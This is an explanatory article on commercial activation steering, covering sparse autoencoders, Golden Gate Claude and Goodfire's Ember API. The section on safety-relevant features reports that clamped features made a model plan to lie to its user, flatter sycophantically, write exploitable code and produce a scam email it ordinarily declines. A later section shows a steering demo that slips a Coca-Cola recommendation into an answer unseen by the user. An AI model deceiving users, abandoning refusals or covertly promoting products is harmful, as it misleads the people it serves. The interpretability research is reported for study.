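# Commercial feature steering: products that let customers change an AI model from the inside

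## What a feature is, and how changing one changes a model's answers

Commercial feature steering is the sale of tools that change a language model's behavior by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs. A business that wants its chatbot to sound more formal would normally write instructions into the text the model receives or train the model further on examples of formal writing. Since 2024 a few companies have sold a third option, in which they find a pattern inside the model that goes with formality and let the customer turn it up or down. The technique comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, drew public attention to it in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Goodfire, an interpretability company, opened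 a paid service of this kind, the Ember API, in December 2024 and has since withdrawn it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts each token of the input into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

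Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to that activation. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far, and gives its width as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

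This additive design makes steering easy. A vector that an engineer adds enters the sum in the same way as a layer's output, and it remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, can also carry an edit at one token into the computation for the tokens that follow.

### From activations to features

The individual numbers in a network rarely mean anything on their own. Early researchers tried to read networks one neuron at a time and found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works better to treat an activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers, and to look for directions in that space. A feature is a direction that corresponds to a concept people can recognize,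 such as a bridge or a formal tone. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Researchers find the hypothesis useful but have tested it less than they would like.

The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately from the language model. It rewrites an activation h as

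h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction of length one, each f is the value of that feature on this token, and e is the error, the part of the activation that the other terms don't capture. The SAE computes each f by multiplying the activation by a set of learned weights, adding a learned offset and turning any negative result into zero. Training minimizes the squared size of e plus a penalty on the total of the feature values. Because every nonzero f adds to the penalty, the sum is sparse, meaning that nearly all the f's are zero on any one token.

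The dictionaries are large. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) describes an SAE trained on 77 million activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, while the SAE has 65,536 features and allows 256 of them on a token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and their sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third for the error term. The feature count can overstate how many features are in use, since about 65% of those in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

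The directions a model learns in training don't come with names. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature's value is highest and look for what they have in common. Another language model often drafts the label. Templeton and colleagues found their Golden Gate Bridge feature this way, then had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 of its activations on a scale from 0 (unrelated text) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations consistently fit the label, while weak ones tended to occur on text about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time this feature is active.

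The objection probably matters less for steering than for monitoring, since a person who steers pushes the feature to the strong end of its range or past it. A bigger problem is that the label describes what makes a feature active, while a customer wants to know what happens when someone turns it up, which only a separate experiment can show. Templeton and colleagues ran one on a feature that became active on mistakes in several programming languages, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When they forced the feature to three times its observed maximum, the model answered correct code with an invented error message. When they forced it to minus five times the maximum, the model predicted the output that broken code would have produced without its bug. The label matched the effect in that case, but Morise cites recent work in which the features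 that people find easiest to interpret are not always the ones that steer best.

### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

Steering means changing activations while the model runs and leaving the weights as they are. The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the steering strength, and every token gets the same push. Clamping instead fixes a feature at a chosen value c whatever the input. If the feature's current value is f, the edit is

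h′ = h + (c − f)d

The clamping formula follows from the SAE's equation. Replacing fd with cd in the sum, while keeping every other term including the error e, changes the activation by exactly (c − f)d. Templeton and colleagues clamped features this way at every token. If they had passed the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model instead, they would have lost e, and the model's answers could have gotten worse for reasons unrelated to the feature.

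For example, let an activation have just two numbers, h = (3, 1), and let the feature's direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose the feature's value is f = 2 and the customer asks for c = 10. The edit adds 8d = (4.8, 6.4) to h, which gives h′ = (7.8, 7.4). The feature's contribution to the activation rises from (1.2, 1.6) to (6, 8), and the remainder, (1.8, −0.6), stays the same.

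On this token, adding d with α = 8 gives the same result as clamping. The two methods differ when the feature is already strong. With f = 9, clamping to 10 adds only one unit of d, or (0.6, 0.8), while a fixed α = 8 still adds (4.8, 6.4) and raises the feature's contribution to 17 units. They differ most at c = 0, where clamping removes the feature from tokens that have it and leaves other tokens unchanged, whereas subtracting a fixed amount changes every token, including those where the feature was absent. At extreme settings the two methods are nearly the same, because holding a feature at ten times its maximum means adding between nine and ten times that maximum on every token, which is close to a constant.

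Steering is useful only within a range of strengths that varies from feature to feature. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between minus ten and ten times a feature's observed maximum, and usually had to go beyond the range found in ordinary text to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while steering changes only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. Morise saw a milder trade-off in Llama. Steering more strongly toward a type of question produced more questions of that type, but beyond some point they became less fluent.

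Editing one feature also changes others, because their directions overlap. Suppose a second feature in the toy example has the direction (1, 0), which has an overlap of 0.6 with d. Adding 8 units of d then also moves the activation 4.8 units along (1, 0), so later layers receive that much more of a concept absent from the input. Feature directions in a real model are much closer to perpendicular, but there are tens of thousands or millions of them. Overlap is one cause of off-target effects, which are changes in behavior that the person steering did not intend.

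### Steering without a sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE is expensive, and steering does not require one. A steering vector is a direction that an engineer computes from contrasting examples. The engineer collects texts that show a behavior and texts that show its opposite, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the averages:

v = (average h over the positive examples) − (average h over the negative examples)

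Whatever the two sets of examples share cancels out, and the rest points from one behavior toward the other. The engineer then adds αv during later runs, as with any direction. The vector also includes any other consistent difference between the sets, so if all the polite texts are longer, it will partly represent length.

A single pair can be enough to visibly change a model's output. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model's activations as it completed the sentence "I hate you because…". The model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Larger sets of pairs give steadier vectors, but developers still have to choose which activations to record. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares the common choices. The activations can come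 from the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer that shows the behavior, or only the answer, and developers can use either the last token of that text or the average over all its tokens.

Preparation takes little data or computing time. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt language models, reports that results stabilize at roughly 80 to 100 pairs, drawing on earlier experiments. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that extracting a related steering signal from 1,000 pairs takes about 15 minutes and 40 gigabytes of graphics memory for a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. By contrast, training an SAE can take billions of activations.

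An SAE is worth training when someone wants to steer many concepts, or does not know in advance which ones to look for. Once it exists, a prompt or two is often enough to find a relevant feature, while each new steering vector needs its own examples. Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven concepts, building each vector from one or two positive and one or two negative examples. The vectors steered about as well as the features in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. The comparison favored features because the researchers had picked concepts where feature steering worked, and they expected that vectors built from more data might do as well or better.

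### Prompts, fine-tuning and who can steer

Steering is an alternative to prompting, which changes the input, and to fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. Ostermann and colleagues compare all three as ways of adapting a model. Most of the practical differences between them come from what each one changes.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
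| What it changes | The input text | The weights | Activations during a run |
| Access it needs | A way to send text | The weights, or a training service from whoever holds them | The model's internals while it runs |
| Preparation | Writing instructions | Training data and computing time | Contrasting examples, or an SAE |
| How to undo it | Delete the instructions | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights | Set the strength to zero |

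Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting as cheap but sensitive to wording, and full fine-tuning as reliable but costly and liable to damage other abilities. Some lighter kinds of fine-tuning train a small add-on module that an engineer can remove. The researchers count reversibility as a strength of steering, but they also note that SAE features have trailed simpler methods in benchmark tests.

Prompting and steering are more alike than the table suggests. A prompt also changes activations, through the model's ordinary computation, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a prompt can be treated as a form of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token. But Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt puts a model into the same internal state as steering does. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite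 vocabulary, so the activations they can produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space, and steering will almost surely miss all of them. The proof covers steering vectors built by subtracting averages as well as random ones, for models with smooth internal functions and ordinary training. The team also searched for matching prompts on three open-weight models and found none that reproduced the steered activations.

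The theorem concerns exact matches between internal states, but different states can lead to the same words, so some prompt might draw the same answer from the unsteered model. Still, the theorem means that a steered model's misbehavior is weak evidence about what users could get from the unsteered model by prompting it.

People who use a closed model such as Claude through a chat window or a text-only API cannot steer it, because they can only exchange text with the model and have no way to add a vector. Only the company that runs the model can steer it. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so any engineer with the necessary hardware can edit its residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists public SAE collections that provide ready-made features for Google's Gemma, Meta's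 Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Customers who do not want to run a model themselves can use a hosted steering API. The vendor runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and the customer sends feature values with each request.

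## Public demonstrations of models with one feature turned up

Only the company that runs a closed model can steer it, so outsiders could not try a steered Claude until Anthropic put one online. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on May 21, 2024, described three SAEs that Anthropic had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Later that week, Anthropic opened the steered model, Golden Gate Claude, to anyone who clicked a bridge icon on its chat website. It took the model down after 24 hours.

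### Golden Gate Claude

The bridge feature comes from the largest of the three dictionaries. To check its label, Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, the feature had the highest average value of any feature. It also became active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

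Those tests show that the feature responds to the bridge. To learn whether it also affects what the model writes, the researchers clamped it to ten times the highest value they had seen in the SAE's training data, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how far it had turned up the feature in the public version.

The model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to nearly anything. Anthropic's examples were a suggestion to spend $10 on the bridge toll, a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and a self-portrait in which the model looked like the bridge. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate." When he asked for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe, the answer had an ingredient list, quantities and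 numbered steps, but it called for a box of bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step was to cross the bridge by helicopter or hot air balloon. The steering left the grammar and layout of a recipe mostly intact but ruined the content. A notice on the page warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

Anthropic called the technique a "precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with telling a model to play a bridge or training it further. The edit was precise in that it changed only one feature out of millions, but it affected most answers. The demonstration is good evidence that the feature causes the model to talk about the bridge, because the predicted topic appeared without any change to the instructions or weights. Anthropic, however, published no scores for the steered model on ordinary tasks, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the change reduced its abilities.

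### Features for deception, flattery and unsafe code

The same paper describes features that Templeton and colleagues considered relevant to safety. They clamped some of these features and compared the model's steered answers with its ordinary ones. The settings in the table are multiples of each feature's highest observed value.

| Feature | Setting | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
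| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a C program with a memory bug that attackers can exploit |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Hailed a user as a genius for "inventing" an old saying |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email after ordinarily declining the request |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
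| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not "forget" a word, as it ordinarily claimed to have done |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |

The researchers also found features for biological weapons production, manipulation, and hiding one's strength until the right moment. They cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features. Human writing contains many examples of betrayal and flattery, so it would be odd if a model trained on a broad sample of it had no internal representation of them. They also said they had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

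The table is better evidence of causation than the bridge alone, since the edits changed very different behaviors in the direction the labels predicted. It is weak evidence of control, because the researchers tuned each setting by hand and showed examples where steering worked. They did not count how often a clamped feature produced its behavior across many prompts, or check what else changed. They said they aimed to test whether features have the expected effects, and they left improving steering to others.

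### What a paying customer would need

A San Francisco hotel might want its booking assistant to recommend the bridge to guests who ask about sightseeing. Golden Gate Claude would do so, but it would also bring up the bridge when a guest asked for a refund, because clamping keeps the feature turned up whatever the guest asks. A lower setting might make the unwanted mentions rarer, but it could also weaken the recommendations the hotel wants. A sentence in the prompt can tell the assistant to recommend the bridge only when guests ask about sightseeing.

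The hotel would also need the assistant to keep getting facts right, and another experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows how steering can interfere with that. They found a feature that becomes active on code that performs addition, clamped it to five times its maximum, and asked what a function that multiplies 1 by 2 would print. The steered model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This is clear evidence that the feature affects the model's answers, but the same error would be a serious fault in a product.

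A feature's label can also mislead a buyer about the direction of its effect. The researchers labeled one feature as awareness of gender bias in professions. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unmodified model offered a mix of "he" and "she." With the feature set to five times its maximum, the model answered that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun, then remarked that this was an example of stereotyping. A company that turned the feature up to make text more balanced would have made it less so.

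The feature a customer wants may also be missing from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, and their largest SAE had about 12 million. A hotel's cancellation policy is presumably rarer in the training data than a London borough. The model may still represent a rare concept through a combination of broader features, but the customer then has to find that combination.

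### Goodfire's preview and "Conscious Llama"

Goodfire let users pick the features themselves. It opened its first preview on September 25, 2024, as a chat page running the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the company trained its SAE on real conversations between people and chatbots, whereas Anthropic had used no chat-formatted text. Goodfire had also tried training on web text, which produced interesting features that were less useful for steering a chatbot. It guessed that many features that set an answer's style become active on the markers between chat turns, which web pages lack.

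After each answer, the page estimated how much each feature had contributed to the answer's wording and listed the strongest contributors. The user could then set any of them to a value between plus and minus its observed maximum, whereas the setting that made Claude describe itself as a bridge was ten times the feature's observed maximum. Goodfire also filtered out a large share of the features it considered harmful.

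Goodfire acknowledged that some features worked reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The researchers suspected that a model may build up some concepts over several layers, including layers after the one they edited, so the edit reaches only part of the concept. They also found groups of near-duplicate features. Turning up one feature in a group was normally enough to strengthen a behavior, but preventing a behavior often required turning down several. This matters to businesses, which often want a chatbot to stop doing something. The automatic labels were weakest on some of the most influential features, which became active on punctuation and chat markers. The labeling model tended to describe the punctuation and miss what the feature did. Goodfire gave no figures for how common these problems were.

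The preview's best-known character was "Conscious Llama," a version of the model with several features changed at once. According to Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published that November, it engaged deeply with questions about consciousness, unlike the unsteered model. The evidence is a screenshot of one response, which shows that the edits changed how the model talks about itself, not that it was conscious. Templeton and colleagues had seen features for robots, ghosts and self-aware AI become active when they asked Claude ordinary questions about itself, and they warned that such activity does not imply that a model has the corresponding qualities. The label "conscious" is also hard to test, because there is no agreed standard for a correct answer.

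In the same post, Goodfire charted the average length of answers at different strengths of steering toward conciseness, as an example of finer control than a prompt offers. The chart covers only length, but a customer would also want to know whether the shorter answers left out anything important.

Goodfire later released features for a larger model through its Ember API, as its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes. At a 2025 conference, Goodfire engineer Mark Bissell demonstrated a case closer to a business problem. He used Ember to inspect a Llama model that had failed to keep something confidential, then steered the model to correct the failure. AI Engineer's account of the talk describes the result as narrow because it covered one particular failure.

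Goodfire withdrew the preview and the API in February 2026. Later that year, its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discussed them in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution. He recalled that steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths, with no effect below it and gibberish above it, and called it "cheating" as a solution. He considered steering excellent proof that researchers have found a mechanism that matters, but said there is still no general method for controlling a model that way. Balsam had a new product to promote, but his assessment is consistent with the problems Goodfire reported in 2024.

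### Paint with Ember

In May 2025 Goodfire applied the idea to images in Paint with Ember, where a user can see at once whether an edit worked. The tool runs on SDXL-Turbo, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that generates images from text. At the layer that determines the overall composition, the model computes an activation for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid covering the image, much as a language model does for each token. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes an SAE for this layer with 10,240 features, about ten of which are active on an average patch.

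Hundreds of features can be active across one image, too many to paint with, so the app bundles them. Let A be the table of feature values, with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. The app looks for two much smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is close to it:

A ≈ WH

Each row of H is a bundle of features, such as "galloping horse" or "grassy field," and W records how strongly each bundle is present in each patch. With three bundles, W has 768 entries, while A has about 2.6 million. Painting a horse in a corner raises the horse entries in W for the patches there, and dragging the horse moves them. Editing a row of H changes what that bundle depicts, for instance by making a sailboat more like a ship with large sails.

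*Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, an earlier academic project from the Swiss university EPFL, gave unusually direct evidence that features cause what appears in an image. With an empty prompt and every other feature switched off, a single feature at this layer could produce a meaningful image. Goodfire used the same method to make a preview picture of each feature. Some of Goodfire's features also adapted to their surroundings. When users painted "hands on face in distress" onto an animal, the animal put its own paws to its face.

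Single features did not always match one recognizable concept. Goodfire found no feature that represented a whole cat's head. A group of features produced one, but the strongest feature in the group produced a strange creature on its own. Some features encoded a position, such as the corners or top edge of the image, and their automatic labels were often wrong. Text prompts also interacted with the painted activations in unintuitive ways, especially when the two conflicted. After user testing, the company limited the prompt to choosing a style. Businesses that steer a chatbot and also give it written instructions may run into similar conflicts. Goodfire did not report how often painted objects came out as intended, or whether painting got people the picture they wanted faster than prompting.

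### Steering a trillion-parameter model live

These demonstrations left open whether steering would work on the much larger models that businesses now use. Goodfire staff addressed that in February 2026 by steering Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Bissell demonstrated it live in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast interview. He asked the model to find out why a large codebase was slow, and while it worked he turned up a feature for Gen Z slang. After a short delay, the slang appeared in both its reasoning and its answers ("this code is actually insane, bro"), and the model kept calling the software tools it needed for the task.

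Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published later that month, describes the engineering behind the demonstration. The company collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking in a single overnight run and trained an SAE on them. This took ten machines, each with eight graphics processors, about six hours. The company stressed that it could steer the model's reasoning as it unfolded, whereas prompting generally changes the output but not the reasoning. It gave no comparison of the two methods to support this.

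The model kept using tools and working on its task while its manner changed, which is a better sign for customers than anything in Golden Gate Claude. However, the demonstration was a single session with no unsteered run for comparison, so it cannot show that the steering did no damage. Nobody established during the demonstration whether the model had found the cause of the slowdown. Slang is also an easy test, since a prompt can ask for it. Bissell called the setup hacky and fragile, but also mentioned more practical features, including one for concision.

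Vibhu Sapra, one of the hosts, said it was still to be determined how live editing would be used in production. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, agreed that it was not clear what the product would be. She thought the value was in adapting a model to a specialist's needs in almost real time, for instance by turning it into an expert legal reasoner.

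## How a hosted steering API works, from feature search to steered answer

With Ember, Goodfire tried to turn these demonstrations into something a company could build into its own software. It opened on December 23, 2024, with two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). A customer wrote a few lines of Python, and Goodfire's computers ran the steered model and sent back the answer. Most public information about how it worked comes from Goodfire's own documentation and sample notebooks, which show selected examples and few test results.

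### Building the dictionaries

Goodfire did most of the work before the first customer request. It ran LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, through each model and recorded the activations at one layer. According to Goodfire's model pages, this was layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 50 of the larger one, both a little past the middle. An SAE trained on each model's activations then represented each token with an average of 91 active features in the smaller model and 121 in the larger.

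Goodfire had found that small dictionaries with few active features work better for steering, while larger dictionaries and layers near the start or end of the model probably work better for classifying text. Ember used the same SAE for both, so customers who wanted a classifier used a dictionary suited to steering.

Claude wrote the labels from text that Goodfire sampled across each feature's range of values. This partly answers the objection that labels based on only the strongest examples are misleading. To check a label, Goodfire gave a language model the label and two samples of text, and asked which one had activated the feature. A harder version mixed one true sample with three distractors and used the ten features with the most similar labels. Both tests measure whether a label predicts when a feature becomes active, but not what happens when a customer turns the feature up. Goodfire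 suggested that a labeling system that tested those effects could do better.

### What a request contains

A customer began by creating a variant, Goodfire's name for a base model plus a list of edits. Creating one did not copy the model or change its weights. Each edit consisted of a feature, a value and one of two modes. "Pin" held the feature at the chosen value (clamping). "Nudge," the default, added the chosen value to the feature's existing value, which is equivalent to adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction.

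In the package's source code, which Goodfire published, a nudge simply adds the value, although Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality* describes nudging as amplifying a feature "where it's already present." In the company's tutorial, nudging a pirate feature by 0.6 made the model answer "Hello. How are you?" with "Ahoy matey!" The greeting doesn't mention pirates, so a nudge evidently also works on text where the feature was absent or nearly absent.

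Values usually fell between −1 and 1. Each saved edit also recorded the feature's maximum observed strength, which suggests that a value of 0.5 meant half that maximum, as in the preview. Negative values pushed the model away from a concept. Contrary Research, which publishes startup research for investors, describes a Goodfire notebook on "knowledge removal" that set celebrity features below zero. The steered model then called Brad Pitt "a very interesting character" and left out his biography. The knowledge was still in the model, so deleting the edit would make it available again.

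Each request included the variant as an extra field. The rest of the request followed the format of OpenAI's API, which many companies' software already used, so a developer could point existing code at Goodfire's address and add the edits.

The edit takes very little computing. A nudge adds one list of numbers to another, and a pin first computes the feature's current value with one more pass over a few thousand numbers. By comparison, producing a token with Llama 3.3 70B takes roughly 70 billion multiplications. Goodfire's expenses were in training the SAEs and running the model.

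### Three ways to find a feature

Goodfire's *Quickstart* lists three ways to choose what to edit. One is feature search, which compares a description in ordinary words with the feature labels and returns the closest matches. A search for pirates in Goodfire's introductory notebook returned features for pirate-related language, pirate characters in fiction, an instruction to role-play as a pirate, mischievous behavior, and mentions of rum. The customer had to guess which one would change the model's speech, and the notebook advised trying several. Search also depends on the quality of the labels. If the feature that makes answers short has a label about punctuation, a customer who types "concise" won't find it.

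Contrastive search starts from examples rather than feature labels. The customer supplies matched pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair showing the behavior to avoid and the other showing the behavior to encourage. Ember returns the features that best distinguish the two sets. The method resembles building a steering vector, but it produces a short list of labeled features that a person can read and edit instead of a single unlabeled direction.

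Goodfire found that a plain comparison also returned many irrelevant features, so customers could add a short description of their goal and have Ember rerank the list by it. One irrelevant feature appears in the notebook's comparison of a standard assistant greeting with a joke about an alligator in a vest. The top result was a feature for telling a joke, but the third was "The user's turn to speak in a conversation." It probably appeared because the notebook had entered the joke as a second message from the user, whereas the greeting came from the assistant. Contrastive search, like a steering vector, also picks up mistakes in preparing the examples.

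Goodfire then nudged the joke feature by 0.5 and asked about the moon. The 8-billion-parameter model's answer included a pun and put the moon about 2,000 miles away. The actual distance is about 239,000 miles, and 2,000 miles is close to the moon's diameter. Goodfire didn't comment on the answer. The notebook shows no unsteered answer to the same question, so the small model may have made the same mistake without steering.

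The third method, Auto Steer, needs only a phrase such as "be funny." According to *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an independent benchmark of the tool from early 2025, Auto Steer writes its own examples with and without the behavior, finds the features that distinguish them, and then searches for the best strength for each. It returns a list of features and strengths that the customer can apply directly. This automates contrastive search, but it also removes the step where a person could notice problems in the examples.

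Once a customer had found a feature, Goodfire's *Accessing Features* offered a function that listed its nearest neighbors. For a feature about whales, the neighbors included marine ecosystems, elephants, naval warfare and swimming safety equipment for children. The list gave a rough idea of the off-target effects that editing the feature might have.

### A support assistant made more concise

Suppose guests of the San Francisco hotel complain that its booking assistant gives long answers. The engineer keeps the existing prompt because it supplies the cancellation policy, and steering adds no information to a model. The engineer then searches for "concise answers" and also runs a contrastive search, which compares a set of long replies with a set of short replies to the same guest questions. The replies in each pair should contain the same facts and courtesies, because if the short ones are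 also curt, the search may return features for rudeness.

Suppose the best candidate is a feature labeled as giving brief, direct answers. The engineer creates a variant of Llama 3.3 70B and nudges the feature by 0.3. When a guest asks whether a Friday booking can still be canceled, the hotel's software sends Goodfire the model's name, the prompt, the question and the edit.

Goodfire's server runs the text through the model's first 50 layers, then adds the feature's direction to the residual stream. The remaining 30 layers process the changed activations, and the server repeats the edit for each new token of the answer. In Goodfire's preview, the SAE ran at every token position. If Ember worked the same way, the edit also applied to the cancellation policy in the input.

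The hotel's software receives an ordinary answer, ideally "Yes, it's free until Wednesday evening" instead of three paragraphs. The engineer would still have to check many answers at several steering strengths, and Goodfire's own example shows what to look for. Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate, and Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

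| Strength | What the answer was like |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | Full pirate speech |
| 0.6 | Most facts correct, but the wrong size for the galaxy |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with sizes in units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong, but still a high score from Claude |

This test covered one feature and one question, so the numbers would differ for conciseness. But the style changed at 0.5 and an error had appeared by 0.6, so the range of usable strengths was narrow. Goodfire itself pointed out that the scoring rewarded style and coherence but did not measure whether the facts were true. An engineer who scored the hotel assistant's answers only on brevity could choose a strength at which it gives guests the wrong cancellation deadline.

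When the engineer is satisfied, Ember can save the variant under a name and an ID so that colleagues in the same organization can load it. Goodfire's sales argument was strongest for companies that need many versions of one assistant. A business with ten customer segments that each want a different mix of brevity and technical detail could keep one prompt and change a few numbers, instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire did not say whether the effects combined predictably when a customer changed several numbers at once.

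### Conditional steering

Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge in answers to everything because the edit was always on. Ember let a customer attach a condition, so that an edit took effect only when another feature was active. If g is the value of the feature in the condition and t is a threshold, then

h′ = h + αd when g > t, and h′ = h otherwise

The hotel could turn up its bridge feature only when a sightseeing feature rises above a threshold, so a guest asking for a refund would get an unsteered answer. Goodfire's tutorial sets a similar condition, making Llama 3 8B talk like a pirate whenever a whale feature goes above 0.1, either in the question or in the answer as the model writes it. A question about squids got an ordinary reply, and a question about whales got "Whales, matey!"

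Customers could combine several features in one condition, or describe the condition in words and let a tool called AutoConditional choose the features and the threshold. They could also stop the model, for instance when pirate features passed 0.75. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), from the University of Pennsylvania and IBM Research, had proposed conditional activation steering a few months before Ember opened. They argued that steering that changes every answer has limited use in content moderation and in assistants that cover one subject.

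Goodfire listed jailbreak resistance among the uses it was most excited about. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Goodfire used contrastive search to find features that become active on such prompts, and the API turned up a refusal feature whenever those features were active. Goodfire said this could "drastically increase the model's robustness to jailbreaks, without affecting performance, latency or cost." It tested the method on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Goodfire's *Jailbreak Resistance* describes the test only briefly, saying that the method drastically lowered the ability to jailbreak the model but giving no figures.

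The claim about latency and cost is plausible, since checking a few features and adding a direction takes negligible computing. The model runs exactly as before when the detector correctly stays off, so the claim about performance holds if the detector very rarely mistakes a harmless question for a jailbreak on the customer's own traffic. Each such false alarm gives the customer's user a refusal. Goodfire gave no false-alarm rate, and the rate could vary a great deal between customers, since ordinary users of a security company or a hospital ask many questions that look suspicious.

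The condition matters because steering toward refusal all the time can make a model perform worse, even on harmless inputs. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found this on several benchmarks with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model.

### Reading features without changing them

Customers could use Ember without steering the model. The API could report the value of every feature on every token, and they could use those values as data.

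Goodfire's main example was a classifier for financial news. It was a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature's value is above some threshold. Goodfire built the tree from three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labeled partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion, and reported 75% accuracy "with minimal tuning." The attraction is that a person can read the tree and see why an item was classified as good news. The company also said that early tests suggested this approach was faster and cheaper than fine-tuning a model or giving it a few worked examples.

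Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features*, a notebook for the older Llama 3 8B, shows how the method worked:

1. It took 100 positive and 100 negative news sentences and ran contrastive search on them, reranked by "bull market" and "bear market." This gave 85 candidate features.
2. It recorded the features' values on up to 150 sentences of each kind and put half of the sentences aside for testing.
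3. It trained a small tree on every single feature, every pair and every group of three, which came to 98,770 trees for the groups of three alone.
4. It kept the tree with the best score on the test half.

The best tree with three features reached a balanced accuracy of about 69%, where guessing would give 50%. That figure is too high, because the tree was chosen from nearly 100,000 by its test score, so some of its success was luck. The contrastive search had also used many of the sentences that later served as test data. One of the three features was labeled "Currency symbols and abbreviations," which has little to do with whether news is good or bad. The notebook also left out neutral sentences, which are common in the text an investor's software would process. If Goodfire chose its 75% tree the same way, a customer should expect lower accuracy on new text.

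In another example, Goodfire found a feature that becomes active when a user asks for code. When the feature passed a threshold, the software replaced a general prompt with a long one asking for complete, working programs, so a user who wanted a poem didn't pay for the coding instructions. The software could also change the prompt in the middle of an answer. Bissell (2025) demonstrated this at a conference in *Why you should care about AI interpretability* by asking which drinks go well with pizza. As the model turned to soft drinks, a feature for beverages became active, and the software inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola. The model then recommended it, in what looked to the user like one continuous answer.

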